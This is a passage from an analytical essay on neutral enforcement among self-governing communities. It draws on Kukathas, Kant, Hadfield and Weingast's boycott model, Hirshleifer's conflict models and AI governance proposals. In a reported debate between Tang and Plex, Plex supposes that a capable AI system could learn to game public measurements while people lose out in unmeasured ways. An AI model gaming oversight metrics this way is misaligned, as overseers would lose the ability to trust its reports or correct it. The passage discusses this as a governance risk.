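Each duty has some kind of neutral justification, but none has a neutral effect. Almost everyone can accept the justification for stopping invasions. The ones for exit and child-rearing are easier to challenge, because a devout community may believe that a vow binds for life and that individual choice is merely what liberals worship. *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* says that the neutral principle cannot be the Bible, *Atlas Shrugged*, or anything else that seems to let one philosophy judge the others. The devout community could say that freedom of exit lets liberalism judge the others.

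One reply is that an enforcer can protect people's ability to leave their communities without claiming that leaving is ever a good idea. It might hold only that communities have disagreed for centuries about whether leaving is good, and that forcing people to stay leads to violence. This justification is neutral in what it claims, but some communities will still reject it.

The tax on movers raises a different problem. Alexander worries that it would be wrong to make a lesbian who had escaped from a Christian island pay taxes to it, and he suggests that she might pay UniGov instead. But UniGov, which also tells children how to leave, would then make money whenever such a person moved. Sending the money elsewhere could fix this, but the example shows how a decision that seemed considerate can give an enforcer an interest in the outcome.

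If Kukathas means that enforcers lack neutrality of effect, he is right, but so does his Federation. A world without an enforcer is easier for communities that are large and well armed, or that are good at keeping their members in. Some ways of life are harder to sustain than others under any set of rules, or under none. His objection is more damaging if it concerns discretion. An enforcer has to decide how hard it is to leave a community and what counts as coercion, and it has a good deal of room to favour somebody in those decisions even if the general rule has a neutral justification.

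### A compulsory lesson on other communities

UniGov's compulsory class tells children about the other communities and how to leave, and also gives them a "basic non-brainwashed view of the world".

The class has a plausible neutral justification, because people can't use a right they have never heard of. Employers in many countries must post notices of workers' legal rights for the same reason, and posting them doesn't amount to advising workers to resign.

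The same class, taught in the same words, can make no difference to one community and slowly destroy another. Children on a liberal island already know that other islands exist, so the class only takes up an afternoon. On a closed religious island, it may end the isolation that the community depends on. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each adult on the religious island raises an average of 1.2 children to adulthood and that 95% of them stay. The population then grows by 14% a generation (1.2 × 0.95 = 1.14) and more than triples in ten generations. If the class lowers the share who stay to 75%, the population shrinks by 10% a generation (1.2 × 0.75 = 0.90), and about a third of it is left after ten generations.

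Kymlicka and Kukathas draw opposite conclusions from this. Kymlicka holds that people should be free to assess and revise their aims, so on his view, as Mises Review explains, a state might compel a group to tell its women about other ways to live. If a fifth of the children leave once they know they can, he could say that only ignorance had kept them there. Kukathas thinks people may reject autonomy as a value, and that respecting conscience means respecting people as they are, not as we would like to remake them. Norton recounts Kukathas's example of a Muslim fisherman in Kelantan, Malaysia, who knows little of the world beyond his locality but has friends, a family, a skill he is proud of and a religion that gives his life meaning. Kukathas suggests that such a man may have an interest in being shielded from challenges to his beliefs.

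But the fisherman is an adult who is content with his life, while the class is for children, some of whom will not be content with theirs, and nobody can tell in advance which ones. The United States Supreme Court faced a version of this problem in *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), when it allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after the eighth grade. Justice William Douglas dissented in part, because most of the children concerned had no chance to say what they wanted.

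The neutral justification also supports only part of Alexander's class. It supports teaching children that other islands exist, that they have a right to leave, and where the embassy is. It does not obviously support teaching a "non-brainwashed" account of the world, since somebody would have to decide whether that includes evolution, or the view that scripture has human authors. UniGov's list of communities also always begins with its own capital, described as an inoffensive, neutral option. An enforcer that took neutrality seriously could shuffle the list and let each community write its own entry, but the lesson would still harm a community that needs its children not to hear it.

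### Walls that protect and trap

The class also conflicts with UniGov's promise to let each community limit its contact with the others. In a subsection of Ramsahoye's *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia* (2026), Aaron Aggarwal calls the general difficulty the "symmetry problem".

A community that fears absorption by a more attractive or more aggressive culture can close its borders and filter what its members see. But these measures also trap its members, suppress dissent, and cut the community off from moral arguments it might have learned from. If it opens up, it is exposed to takeover again. Aggarwal treats these two dangers as ends of a single trade-off. An authority like UniGov could impose these restrictions, but they could also arise without one, because communities that failed to defend themselves would disappear and the closed ones would remain. Abolishing the enforcer, as Kukathas would,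 therefore does not solve the problem.

Aggarwal thinks there is a way out only if defences can be selective. For example, an island might keep foreign television off its public screens but let any member who walked to the embassy watch whatever she liked. Whether such partial defences would work depends on whether persuasion or protection against it is stronger once AI can do both, and he regards this as an open empirical question. If persuasion is much stronger, a single visit to the embassy might change someone's values, which would give the island some reason to monitor who goes there.

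The rest of Ramsahoye's article shows how quickly an attempt to hold the middle ground stops being neutral. Ramsahoye wants minimum liberal standards, particularly free entry and exit, and would allow targeted non-violent intervention against regimes that lock their members in. Ramsahoye also wants to contain cultures that try to spread everywhere, and says that if defences against persuasion fail, such cultures would have to be excluded from the system, or even eliminated. This can be justified without ranking ways of life, since one expanding culture could end all the others. But many religions teach a duty to convert the world, so an enforcer on these terms would treat a peaceful missionary church, unlike a commune of potters, as a danger.

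### Credible neutrality

Perhaps an enforcer does not have to be neutral in every sense, as long as the communities can see that nobody has rigged it. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed such a standard in *Credible Neutrality As A Guiding Principle* (2020). He calls a mechanism credibly neutral if people can easily see, just from its design, that it does not discriminate for or against anyone in particular. He accepts that neutrality is never total, but offers four rules for getting close to it. An enforcer would find some of these rules much easier to follow than others.

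An enforcer could mostly follow the principle of not writing specific people or outcomes into the mechanism. For example, the rule "No community may invade another" refers to no one in particular. UniGov violates the principle by giving its own capital a special place, but it could stop doing so.

**An enforcer could use open rules and let the public verify how it carries them out.** Publishing the rules is easy, but verification is harder because an inspector looking for hidden weapons cannot always reveal where she is going or who tipped her off. If the enforcer were an AI system, the communities could inspect its code and still be unable to tell how it would decide a new case.

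Keeping the rules simple to state doesn't make them all simple to apply. The ban on invasion is fairly simple to apply because everyone can see an army cross a strait. To apply the ban on coercing people who want to leave, an enforcer would need to know families and religions in detail, including what a particular silence at dinner meant.

The rules should not change too often, but this requirement is in tension with the enforcer's purpose. New weapons and new kinds of mind will require new rules, and each amendment gives someone a chance to favour their friends.

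An enforcer that only stopped invasions could come reasonably close to Buterin's standard. One that also guaranteed exit would fall short when neighbours already suspect each other's motives. The standard also concerns how a mechanism treats particular people, so a 5% tax could meet it by being simple, public, stable and the same for everyone, even though it takes everything the monks can spare.

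### What tests of AI even-handedness measure

A machine enforcer need not have a capital to promote or a budget to protect, which would remove some of these objections. It would still need to be even-handed, and AI developers and researchers have begun to measure something like that in chatbots. Fisher and colleagues argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible — But Here Is How to Approximate It* (2025) that complete neutrality is unattainable, because bias enters through training data, algorithms and users' own interactions, and because people disagree about what neutrality is. They treat it as a matter of degree and propose eight techniques for approximating it, such as presenting several reasonable views in an answer or declining to take a side. Another is to make many AI systems available, each with its own leanings, so that neutrality comes from the range of systems. A single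 enforcer could use most of these techniques but hardly that last one, because people would have no other enforcer to choose.

In November 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an evaluation that used 1,350 pairs of prompts covering 150 contested topics and nine types of task. Each pair asked for the same kind of work from opposing political positions, such as an essay for a policy and an essay against it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two answers showed equal depth and quality of engagement. Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed in 97% of pairs, Grok 4 in 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 in 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 94%, GPT-5 in 89% and Llama 4 in 66%. These models have since had successors. The gaps among the top four are small, and Anthropic used its own model to grade its own products and its competitors', although it checked the results with other graders. The test also concentrated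 on American politics and on single exchanges.

High scores on a test like this are welcome but weak evidence that a system would enforce rules evenly. The test covers two sides, left and right, while an archipelago might have hundreds, including some that reject the terms in which the others argue. The model can also write a good essay for each side without choosing between them, but an enforcer has to rule against somebody. For example, a system could write equally good essays for and against religious schooling and still send its teacher to every island.

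Much of an enforcer's bias could also lie in where it chooses to look. Suppose two islands have 1,000 households each, and on each island ten households are holding someone against her will. The enforcer inspects 100 households at random on one island and 500 on the other, and judges every case correctly. On average it will find one offender on the first island and five on the second. The second island will look five times as bad in the public record, and a reviewer who reads only the judgments will find no errors.

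The categories an enforcer uses may be a problem too. *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (Mushkani, 2026) distinguishes systems that produce diverse outputs from systems whose categories the affected people can contest. One of its cases is a project that worked with 30 community organisations to train an image generator to depict inclusive public spaces. Participants proposed 634 concepts, which workshops reduced to six criteria, and the project collected 37,710 comparisons between pairs of images. A majority vote then turned those judgments into preferences for one image over another. People often preferred neither image, and a neutral answer could mean that the two were balanced, that the picture showed too little, or that the raters disagreed about what safety or comfort was, but the training method made little use of those differences.

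An AI enforcer could do the same with coercion. It might give every island an equally patient hearing on whether its treatment of leavers counted as coercion, while giving none of them a say in how coercion was defined. A more useful test would give the system identical facts about a person trying to leave, change only her community, and see whether the ruling changed. That would detect favouritism between communities, but the system could pass every time even if its definition was harder on some ways of life than others.

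## The case for enforcement by the communities themselves

An enforcer that stands above the communities can keep applying a definition of coercion that most of them reject. Under coalition enforcement, the communities could refuse to act on such a definition. Their combined strength lasts only as long as they agree to use it, so supporters think nobody would acquire the means to rule everyone else.

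### Kant's federation of free states

In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), the philosopher Immanuel Kant looked for a way to end wars between states without putting a single ruler over them. One of its main articles bases the law of nations on "a federation of free states".

Kant thought that nature keeps peoples apart by giving them different languages and religions. At first, he thought, these differences cause hatred and provide excuses for war. As cultures develop and peoples interact more, they come to agree on more principles, and in his view the peace that follows rests on a balance among vigorous competitors. A despot could also bring peace by weakening every other power, but Kant placed that peace on the "graveyard of freedom". He also expected trade to promote peace, because he thought it was incompatible with war and would eventually attract every people.

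Kant gives one example of states acting together against a dangerous member. A state that borrows heavily to fight wars will eventually go bankrupt and harm innocent states too, so he thinks those states may ally against it. He hopes that a powerful and enlightened republic might become the center of a federation that other states would join by choice.

Kant's objection to a world state may not rule out a "state of states" that its members freely create. *Approaching Perpetual Peace* (2004) connects his fear of despotism with one established by coercion. Over the years, Kant changed his mind about how much power the common institution should have, and scholars still disagree about his position.

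Kant's federation would protect an island from invasion, but it would do little for a daughter whose island refuses to let her leave. Another of his articles forbids any state to interfere by force with the constitution or government of another. He says a badly governed state should serve as a warning to its neighbours, and that setting a bad example does not violate anyone's rights. Kant could accept this rule because he also required every state to have a republican constitution, by which he meant representative government. An archipelago that admits absolute monarchies would not have that protection.

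Trade and the balance of power also do more to explain why a state might avoid starting a war than why it would join one on behalf of a distant neighbour. For coalition enforcement to work, communities need a reason to take on the burden of punishing wrongs done to others.

### Punishment without a central force

Hadfield and Weingast (2011), a legal scholar and a political scientist, offer such a reason in *What is Law?*, which asks whether people could have something recognisable as law if no official ever enforced it. They imagine a seller who deals year after year with two buyers, both of whom pay in advance. The seller can sometimes save money by cutting corners on one buyer's order. No police force or court can penalise the seller, and the buyers cannot set up an agency to do so. A buyer can only respond by refusing to trade for a while.

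Suppose, using invented numbers, that each order sells for 100 and costs 55 to fill properly, and that everyone values next year's money at 90% of this year's. A seller who treats both buyers well makes 90 this year and 90 next year, which is worth 171 today. If it cheats one buyer, it makes 145 this year. If only that buyer stays away next year, the seller still makes 45 from the other, for a total worth 185.5 today, so cheating pays. If both stay away, the seller has only the 145, which is less than the 171 it would have made honestly. In general, a boycott by the cheated buyer alone fails to deter cheating, but a joint boycott succeeds, when the cost of filling an order lies between δP/(1 + δ) and 2δP/(1 + 2δ), where P is the price and δ is the value today of one unit of next year's money. With these figures, the range is about 47 to 64.

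A joint boycott faces two obstacles. The first is that it comes after the cheated buyer has already lost its money, and it means giving up a purchase that is worth making on average, even from a seller who sometimes cheats. The other buyer has lost nothing and doesn't care what happens to the cheated one.

The second is that the buyers may disagree about what counts as cheating. A late delivery could ruin a buyer that keeps no stock but make no difference to one with a full warehouse. Neither buyer can tell what the other will consider cheating, and the seller cannot tell which savings will drive customers away.

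Hadfield and Weingast add an institution whose only role is to classify conduct as wrongful or not. Their examples include a village's customs as its elders state them, the English common law and the Archbishop of Hamburg. When a buyer complains, the institution announces whether the seller did wrong. It also makes enough of its reasoning public for all three parties to predict how it would rule in a new case.

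This settles what counts as a violation, but buyers also need a reason to punish one. Each buyer privately judges whether the institution recognises enough of its own grievances to be worth supporting, and others infer that judgement from what the buyer does. If buyer B does nothing about a wrong to buyer A, A and the seller both conclude that B has given up on the system. A then stops boycotting, since a lone boycott achieves nothing, and the seller is free to cheat both of them from then on. B therefore punishes the wrong to A to keep its own protection. As long as the seller understands this, it behaves well and nobody has to boycott.

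### What the communities would have to agree on

The buyers do not need to share the institution's values, or each other's. To continue the example, suppose an order is worth 150 to a buyer, and an undeterred seller would cheat the buyer in one year out of five. Trading with such a seller gains the buyer 20 a year on average (0.8 × 150 − 100), so a year's boycott costs the buyer 20. If the institution recognises a share *r* of the buyer's grievances, deterrence is worth 30*r* in each later year, or 270*r* in today's money. The boycott is worthwhile if 270*r* is at least 20, so the institution needs to recognise only about 7% of the buyer's grievances.

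This result depends heavily on how patient the buyers are. A buyer that valued next year's money at half of this year's would want the institution to recognise about 67%. Both figures also assume that the other buyer is certain to join in, and any doubt raises them. Still, the calculation is encouraging for communities with little in common. A devout island and a libertarian one could both support a code that ignored most of what each considers wicked, provided it protected them from invasion and they expected to need that protection for a long time.

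Hadfield and Weingast derive several conditions from the model, some by proof and others by informal argument:

- The rulings must follow general principles that stay fairly stable and apply to future conduct. Otherwise nobody could judge whether supporting the institution today will bring protection later.
- The code must cover the interests of everyone whose help the punishment requires.
- Each case must have one answer, so someone must have the last word when the rules are unclear. Hadfield and Weingast suggest that this is why a complex legal system usually has a single supreme court.
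- The answer must not depend on who works it out, so the people who give the rulings should have no stake in them.
- The institution must reason in public and let the parties present their own information, because it cannot otherwise learn what they regard as a wrong.

The arbiter has a practical reason to stay neutral. If it favoured one community, it would recognise fewer of the others' grievances, and those communities would eventually stop enforcing its rulings. UniGov's officials could ignore such a loss of support for much longer because they have an army. Kukathas would still object to the final court, but communities can dissent from this one by not helping to enforce its guilty verdicts.

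A buyer who refused to join a boycott would lose a great deal, because the model requires every buyer to take part and a single refusal ends everyone's protection. If a violator had five neighbours and each independently had a 90% chance of joining, all five would join only about 59% of the time. Hadfield and Weingast prove that an order enforced by boycotts could sustain itself with one seller and two buyers, but they do not show how one would arise. They mention medieval Iceland and Gold Rush California as places that apparently had law without a central enforcer, though historical cases need separate examination.

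The condition about whose interests the code must cover leaves the exit right poorly protected. Hadfield and Weingast consider adding a third buyer, a peasant, whose participation the boycott doesn't need. Their result then allows a code that punishes the seller only for cheating members of the elite. A woman whose island will not let her leave is in the peasant's position, because she brings no ships to the coalition. Other communities might protect her because they want immigrants, for example, or fear for their own citizens who have married into the island. But self-interest gives them a much stronger reason to enforce the ban on invasion than the right to exit.

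In a later paper, which Econlib summarises, Hadfield and Weingast argue that even governments cannot sustain the rule of law without a lot of private enforcement. If they are right, UniGov would depend on the islands' cooperation more than we might expect given its military, though a machine like Yudkowsky's Sysop might not need anybody's cooperation.

### A common force that the communities can defeat

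The parties in this model have to decide each time whether to punish a violator. A standing force would spare them most of these decisions, if they could be sure it would not turn on them. One way to arrange this is to make the force dependent on the communities. It could defeat any single violator, but the communities acting together could defeat it or cut off its resources.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that six communities have strengths of 25, 20, 15, 15, 15 and 10. If the strongest breaks the rules, a common force with a strength above 25 can defeat it without help. If the force abuses its power and the strongest community stands aside, the other five have a combined strength of 75 and can defeat any force weaker than that. A force with a strength between 25 and 75 is therefore strong enough to enforce the rules and weak enough to be stopped. This range narrows quickly as the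 violators become stronger.

| Who breaks the rules | Their strength | Strength of the others | Workable strength of the common force |
|---|---|---|---|
| The strongest community | 25 | 75 | Between 25 and 75 |
| The two strongest together | 45 | 55 | Between 45 and 55 |
| The three strongest together | 60 | 40 | None |
| A single community that has grown to hold 55 of the 100 | 55 | 45 | None |

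The force must be stronger than the violators but weaker than everyone else combined, which is impossible once the violators hold half of all strength. A dependent force therefore cannot protect the other communities from one that holds more than half. A community that slowly outgrew its neighbours, as in the earlier example, would eventually pass that threshold without breaking any rule.

The upper limit on the force's strength is lower if the strongest community joins a rogue force instead of standing aside. The other five could then defeat the pair only if the force's strength were below 50. If the two strongest communities both joined it, the remaining four would have a strength of 55 against 45 plus the force's, so they could win only if the force's strength were below 10, which is too weak to restrain anybody. The communities are therefore fairly safe from a dependent force that goes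 rogue alone or with one large community, but not from one that does so with two.

These figures describe the strength the communities have left after contributing to the common force. If each contributed the same share of its original strength, that share would have to be between 20% and about 43% for the force to handle the strongest community, and between about 31% and 35% for it to handle the two strongest together. Communities would need good information to set the share within such a narrow range.

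UniGov already relies on the islands' contributions, so it could work this way if the islands also kept their own forces. Suppose they do, and each pays yearly in proportion to its strength. If UniGov had a strength of 40 and every island except the strongest stopped paying, UniGov could afford a strength of only 10.

A violator can stop paying as well. If UniGov had a strength of 30 and the strongest island withheld its quarter of the budget, UniGov's strength would fall to 22.5 and it could no longer defeat that island. It would need an initial strength above about 33 to defeat the island without that money. Stored weapons would help UniGov withstand a violator's refusal to pay, but they would also let UniGov fight on for years after the other islands had tried to stop it by withholding funds.

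The arithmetic rests on assumptions that could easily fail.

The argument assumes that strengths add up, but five fleets that have never trained together may fight worse than one fleet of the same total size. An advantage for defenders matters even more. If everyone fought twice as well at home, the common force would need a strength above 50 to overcome the strongest community on its own ground. But the other five could defeat the force at its own base only if its strength were below 37.5, so no size would work. With these six communities, that happens once defenders gain an advantage of about 73%. The communities could still try to starve the force, and strong defences would make invasion less of a danger. The main loss would be the ability to rescue people from a community that holds them prisoner.

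**Everyone knows how well armed the communities and the common force are.** The limits mean little if a community can hide an arsenal or the common force can secretly exceed its upper limit.

**Everyone has to use their strength when it is needed.** The force has to obey an order to fight, even against the home community of some of its officers. The communities have to recognise when the force has gone too far, but one may see a raid as a rescue while another sees it as an invasion. The institution in Hadfield and Weingast's model could help them recognise this if it could also declare the force itself in violation and stayed outside the force's chain of command.

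### Whether communities can hold without a top layer

Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, proposes organising AI along similar lines, with many local systems called kami, after the guardian spirits of Japan's Shinto tradition. Each would look after one community or place, so the guardian of a river would have no mandate over the forest. Tang would limit the systems by capping their resources, giving them expiry dates and requiring fresh democratic approval before any of them took on a wider task. Tang accepts that without such limits they might expand beyond their original jobs.

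In a published conversation with Tang, Plex, who has worked in AI safety for about a decade, doubted that such a world would be stable. Plex imagined several superhuman systems, each looking after a population of humans while competing for power. Systems that devoted fewer resources to their humans would have more for the competition and would win over time. A rule that each must support 100,000 people would lead them to do so with as few resources as possible.

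Plex thought this was avoidable only if the most powerful systems had jointly committed to protecting certain values and would punish any that defected. Plex's example was Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, in which superintelligent Minds run spaceships full of people. If one Mind did something repulsive, the others would unite to stop it.

Tang agreed that a community that governs itself well can still lose to an aggressor nobody can punish. Both wanted a stable system that prevents the worst outcomes and leaves plenty of freedom within it, but they disagreed about how to achieve it.

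Tang would begin with existing communities, use today's AI to help them cooperate better, and develop technologies that favour defence. If defence became strong enough, stopping rogue actors would be easy. Otherwise, the better-defended groups would have to establish norms that the largest powers later adopted and enforced. Tang's precedent was the Montreal Protocol, a treaty that phased out ozone-depleting chemicals. It set a deadline before substitutes were commercially viable at scale, which pushed companies to develop them.

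Plex replied that those substitutes did not cost very much, and that nobody has held back a technology of anything like AI's economic and strategic importance. AI systems with fewer limits would earn more money, so businesses would keep loosening the limits. They could do this gradually, and the change would be much easier to hide than to detect. Tang suggested public measurements to show when AI was changing society in ways people did not want. Plex thought this would delay the problem, but that a sufficiently capable system would learn to produce good measurements while people lost out in ways that nobody was measuring.

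The ozone treaty is some evidence that many states can agree to give up a profitable product, but weaker evidence that they could stop one of them from secretly pursuing a decisive military advantage. Plex's point about concealment is the most serious objection to coalition enforcement in general, because Hadfield and Weingast assume that everyone can see what the seller did.

Plex's solution does not require a single enforcer, however. The Minds of the Culture have no ruler and restrain one another, although Plex regards them as a kind of singleton because they have effectively merged their values. Hadfield and Weingast's buyers do not need shared values, but their code protects only those whose help is needed to enforce it. Under such a code, a group of powerful AI systems could keep the peace among themselves while neglecting everyone else. People would be better protected if the systems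 needed human help to punish one another, perhaps because people still controlled the electricity supply.

A reader of Tang's proposal raised a harder case, in which a community's AI has persuaded all its members that they should maximise suffering among themselves. The reader asked whether other communities' AIs could cut off that community's vital materials or block the sunlight from its solar panels, and whether its AI could then do the same to communities it disapproved of. Under rules that forbid only aggression and blocking exit, neither side could do this as long as everyone was free to leave. A coalition that wanted to intervene would need another common rule and would have to accept being judged by it too.

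### Proposals for several centres of authority over AI

Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, want AI systems to help people flourish as well as avoid harming them. They argue for many legitimate centres of oversight instead of one, because people disagree about what a good life is. They accept that a central authority might manage some harm prevention, but think a central attempt to define the good life would inevitably become paternalistic or authoritarian. They contrast their approach with that of China, where the law requires generative AI to conform to core socialist values.

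In their proposal, communities and professional bodies would write their own norms into software that sits between a general AI model and its users. For example, a parent could buy a homeschooling package from an educational charity. Members who disagreed with their group's norms could copy the software, change it and leave, so no group would need to win control of the underlying model. This kind of exit is far easier than leaving an island because nobody has to give up a house or a family. For the same reason, it does not help people whose community physically prevents them from leaving.

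Their suggestions for enforcement include licensed private regulators and public records of how AI agents have behaved. Payment companies might also agree to deal only with trusted agents. This would work much like Hadfield and Weingast's boycott, because the companies could together put a dishonest agent out of business even though none of them could arrest it. Some functions would remain central, since governments would license the regulators and a trusted third party would run the payment companies' shared system.

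Laukkonen and colleagues also see promise in public documents that set out how an AI model should behave, such as the roughly eighty-page constitution Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026. In an earlier project with Anthropic, the Collective Intelligence Project had a representative group of 1,000 people draft principles for a model. The resulting model showed less social bias and performed equally well on standard tests. OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT, surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world and changed parts of its specification, but it rejected some proposals as too risky.

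These exercises gave outsiders a say in the rules, one of the conditions Hadfield and Weingast derive, but no part in enforcement. OpenAI could reject a proposal and carry on, whereas an arbiter that depended on communities to enforce its rulings would have to worry about losing their support.

*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes keeping a central layer. It draws on James Madison, one of the main designers of the American constitution, to argue that purely central power becomes brittle and purely distributed power breaks down into chaos. Under the plan, communities could veto the local use of AI systems, and AI's authority over decisions would expire unless somebody renewed it. A central body could demand evidence and impose penalties, and central rules could keep AI out of decisions such as criminal sentencing. Power would shift towards the centre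 when AI endangered the whole system, and back to the communities when central control became too rigid. The plan assumes the courts and institutions of a liberal democracy, which an archipelago might not have.

Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues recommend expiry dates partly because governments tend to keep emergency powers after the emergency has passed. An expiry date would also suit a dependent force. If its mandate ended every five years unless most of the communities renewed it, they could get rid of it without a revolt, although it would still have to be weak enough for them to defeat if it refused to disband. Renewal could not require unanimity, because a community planning a war could then abolish the force by voting against it.

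## Whether communities can restrain their strongest member

A community can lose every vote on a war and still start it. Critics of coalition enforcement expect that the other communities would not stop it. A strong community might gain so much by fighting that no threat deters it, and its neighbours might gain so little by stopping it that they don't intervene.

### What an advantage in strength is worth

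In *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, the economist Jack Hirshleifer (1995) studies rivals who can seize one another's resources with no authority over them. He calls this condition anarchy and argues that it is a fragile kind of order rather than chaos. His examples include states competing for the world's resources, gangs in Prohibition-era Chicago and elephant seals fighting over females. Each rival divides its resources between production and fighting, and the fighting determines how much each ends up with.

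An earlier article of his, *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* (1989), sets out the formula for two rivals:

*p*₁ = *F*₁^*m* / (*F*₁^*m* + *F*₂^*m*)

Here *F*₁ and *F*₂ are the amounts of effort the two sides put into fighting, and *p*₁ is the first side's share of the prize, or its chance of winning all of it. The exponent *m*, the decisiveness of fighting, measures how strongly an advantage in effort affects the result. The two sides get equal shares for any *m* if they put in equal effort, but their shares can be very different if they don't.

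| Decisiveness (*m*) | Share won by spending twice as much | Share won by spending three times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59% | 63% |
| 1 | 67% | 75% |
| 2 | 80% | 90% |
| 5 | 97% | Over 99% |

As *m* grows without limit, the larger side becomes certain to win, which is what the arithmetic for a dependent force assumed.

Hirshleifer finds that anarchy lasts only under two conditions. The first is that extra fighting effort brings strongly diminishing returns, so *m* must be low enough. Suppose two islands fight over everything in each generation, and both always spend the same fraction of their resources on fighting. If one starts with twice as much as the other and *m* is 0.5, its advantage shrinks to 1.41 to 1 after one generation and 1.19 to 1 after two. If *m* is 2, the advantage grows to 4 to 1 and then 16 to 1, and the weaker island soon has almost nothing.

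His other condition is that everyone's income stays above the minimum needed to survive. Fighting uses up resources that could have produced something, and more rivals means more fighting. In a version of the model in Hausken (2005), *Production and conflict models versus rent-seeking models*, *n* identical rivals fight over their combined output. If each chooses its best level of effort, each ends up with 1/(1 + *m*(*n* − 1)) of what it would have had in peace. With *m* at 0.5, two islands keep 67% each and six keep 29% each. If an island needed a fifth of its peacetime income to survive, nine islands could just manage, but a tenth would push all of them below the minimum.

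When anarchy breaks down, Hirshleifer expects either a formless scramble in which nobody holds territory, or a hierarchy. In the Archipelago, a hierarchy would probably mean that the strongest island had made itself the enforcer.

Hirshleifer treats each rival as a single actor, but a community has to get its own members to fight. Hausken (2006), in *The Stability of Anarchy and Breakdown of Production*, adds this problem and gets the opposite result, a mixture of production and fighting that is stable even when *m* is well above 1. Each member would rather leave the fighting to others, which limits how much a group fights. The mixture still becomes less stable as fighting gets more decisive. Free riding is usually seen as a weakness of coalitions, but it also restrains aggressors. It would restrain them less if a community could conscript its members, or if its members were digital minds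 built to want the same thing.

Geography and technology matter too. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2007), in *Economics of Conflict*, review a version of the formula that gives one side an advantage, usually the defender. If a defender would win two fights out of three against an equal opponent, and *m* is 1, an attacker needs twice the defender's strength for an even chance. Hirshleifer thinks the difference between the two forces predicts the result better than their ratio when refuges, poor information or the winner's exhaustion let the loser keep something. Having no weapons can then be stable for both sides, which is impossible under the ratio formula because the first side to buy a single gun would take everything.

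Caring about the future can lead to war as well as peace. Hadfield and Weingast's buyers joined the boycott because they valued later years of protection. But Garfinkel and Skaperdas point out that a victory can improve the winner's position for a long time, whereas a settlement may have to be renegotiated under the same threat every year. A ruler who cares a lot about the next fifty years may therefore choose a war that a short-sighted ruler would avoid.

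Alliances, which the discussion so far leaves out, change who benefits from decisive fighting. Take the six communities from the earlier example, with strengths of 25, 20, 15, 15, 15 and 10, and suppose that the strongest attacks one of the others. If *m* is 2 and all five fight back together, they have a 90% chance of winning. The chance falls to 66% if only the communities with strengths of 20 and 15 fight, and to 39% if the one with 20 fights alone. When *m* is 0.5, the full alliance has a 63% chance and the community with 20 has a 47% chance alone. An alliance therefore helps most where weapons are decisive, but its chances also fall most there if some members don't fight.

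### Members that nobody needs

Niou and Ordeshook (1986), in *A Theory of the Balance of Power in International Systems*, ask when self-interest alone would lead states to defend one another. In their model, leaders want more resources but care first about their countries' survival, and before joining a war or an alliance they consider what situation it would leave them in. Niou and Ordeshook distinguish stability in which no state's existence is in danger from a stronger kind in which no state is in danger of losing any resources either.

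Balancing protects a member only if its strength can turn a losing coalition into a winning one. Suppose four islands have strengths of 35, 33, 27 and 5, and a coalition needs more than half of the total to win. Any two of the three larger islands win together, since even the weakest pair has 60, so the island with 27 is as useful an ally as the island with 35. The smallest island is useful to nobody, because joining any one of the others makes at most 40, which still loses, and any two of the others already win without it.

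If the island with 35 conquers the smallest, it rises to 40, and the other two can still defeat it with their combined 60. Neither has become less safe, so neither has a selfish reason to rescue the smallest. If the strongest island conquered the one with 27 instead, it would have 62, and the others could no longer stop it. The island with 33 would therefore have to fight as soon as the attack began or lose its independence.

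The danger to the smallest island comes from how strength is divided among the other three, not from its own size. If their strengths were 48, 26 and 21, the islands with 26 and 21 would have only 47 between them. They would need the smallest island's 5 to outweigh the strongest, so they would have good reason to protect it. A weak community may therefore be safer beside one power that frightens everyone than among several that feel secure.

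An island whose help is needed may survive and still lose land. In the first example, suppose the islands with 35 and 33 threaten the one with 27. To survive, the threatened island could give 15 of its strength to the largest, leaving the four with 50, 33, 12 and 5. The largest would then have exactly half, and the other three could not stop it if it gained any more. They must therefore defend one another, including the smallest, so all four survive.

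Foresight can sometimes restrain the powerful. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin consider a society in which a group with more guns can eliminate a group with fewer, after which part of the winning group can turn on the rest. Under that rule, the islands with 33 and 27 could destroy the one with 35, but the island with 33 could then destroy its partner. The weaker member of any pair faces the same danger, so it has reason to refuse. The three larger islands can eliminate the smallest without this worry, because none of them would have a majority afterwards.

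Even this protection is uncertain when luck affects who wins. *Power Consolidation* (Polborn and Polborn, 2025) models three people who share power in an authoritarian state, where the result of any fight is partly random. In the model, two of them may attack the third even though both know they will fight each other if they succeed.

Other models give small states better prospects. Horowitz (2001) calls a country crucial if a coalition needs it to deter a threat, and shows that if some coalition is always available against any threat, even countries that are not crucial keep all their resources. This is a strong assumption, since nobody has a reason to form a coalition for the smallest island. He also lists things that could make the balance fail, including weapons that favour attack, economic growth and alliances too rigid to change. Wagner (1986), in *The Theory of Games and the Balance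 of Power*, finds that systems of two to five states can be stable. In a later model, Niou and Ordeshook conclude that there is at least one abstract world in which every state stays sovereign under anarchy without outside enforcement. Their result shows that coalition enforcement is possible, but doesn't show that it is likely.

Communities could do better than these models suggest if they cared about something besides their own safety, or if failing to help one victim convinced everyone that the rules would no longer hold. Fear of that collapse sustains the order in Hadfield and Weingast's model, but it protects an island whose help nobody needs no better than it protected the peasant in their model.

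### The Holy Roman Empire after 1648

The Holy Roman Empire, which covered most of German-speaking Europe, was one of history's closer approximations to an enforced archipelago. It had hundreds of largely self-governing territories under an elected emperor, who had no imperial army large enough to coerce the strongest princes. The Peace of Westphalia, which ended the Thirty Years' War in 1648, gave Catholics and Protestants legal parity. On religious questions, the Diet, the Empire's assembly, could divide into a Catholic and a Protestant body, which then had to reach a settlement because neither could outvote the other.

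The treaty also gave individuals some protection. A place kept the public worship it had in 1624, even if its ruler later changed religion. Subjects whose confession was not permitted in their territory could emigrate and keep or sell their property, and a ruler who wanted them gone usually had to give them at least three years to leave. These protections covered Catholics, Lutherans and Calvinists, but important parts of them did not apply in most of the Habsburg lands.

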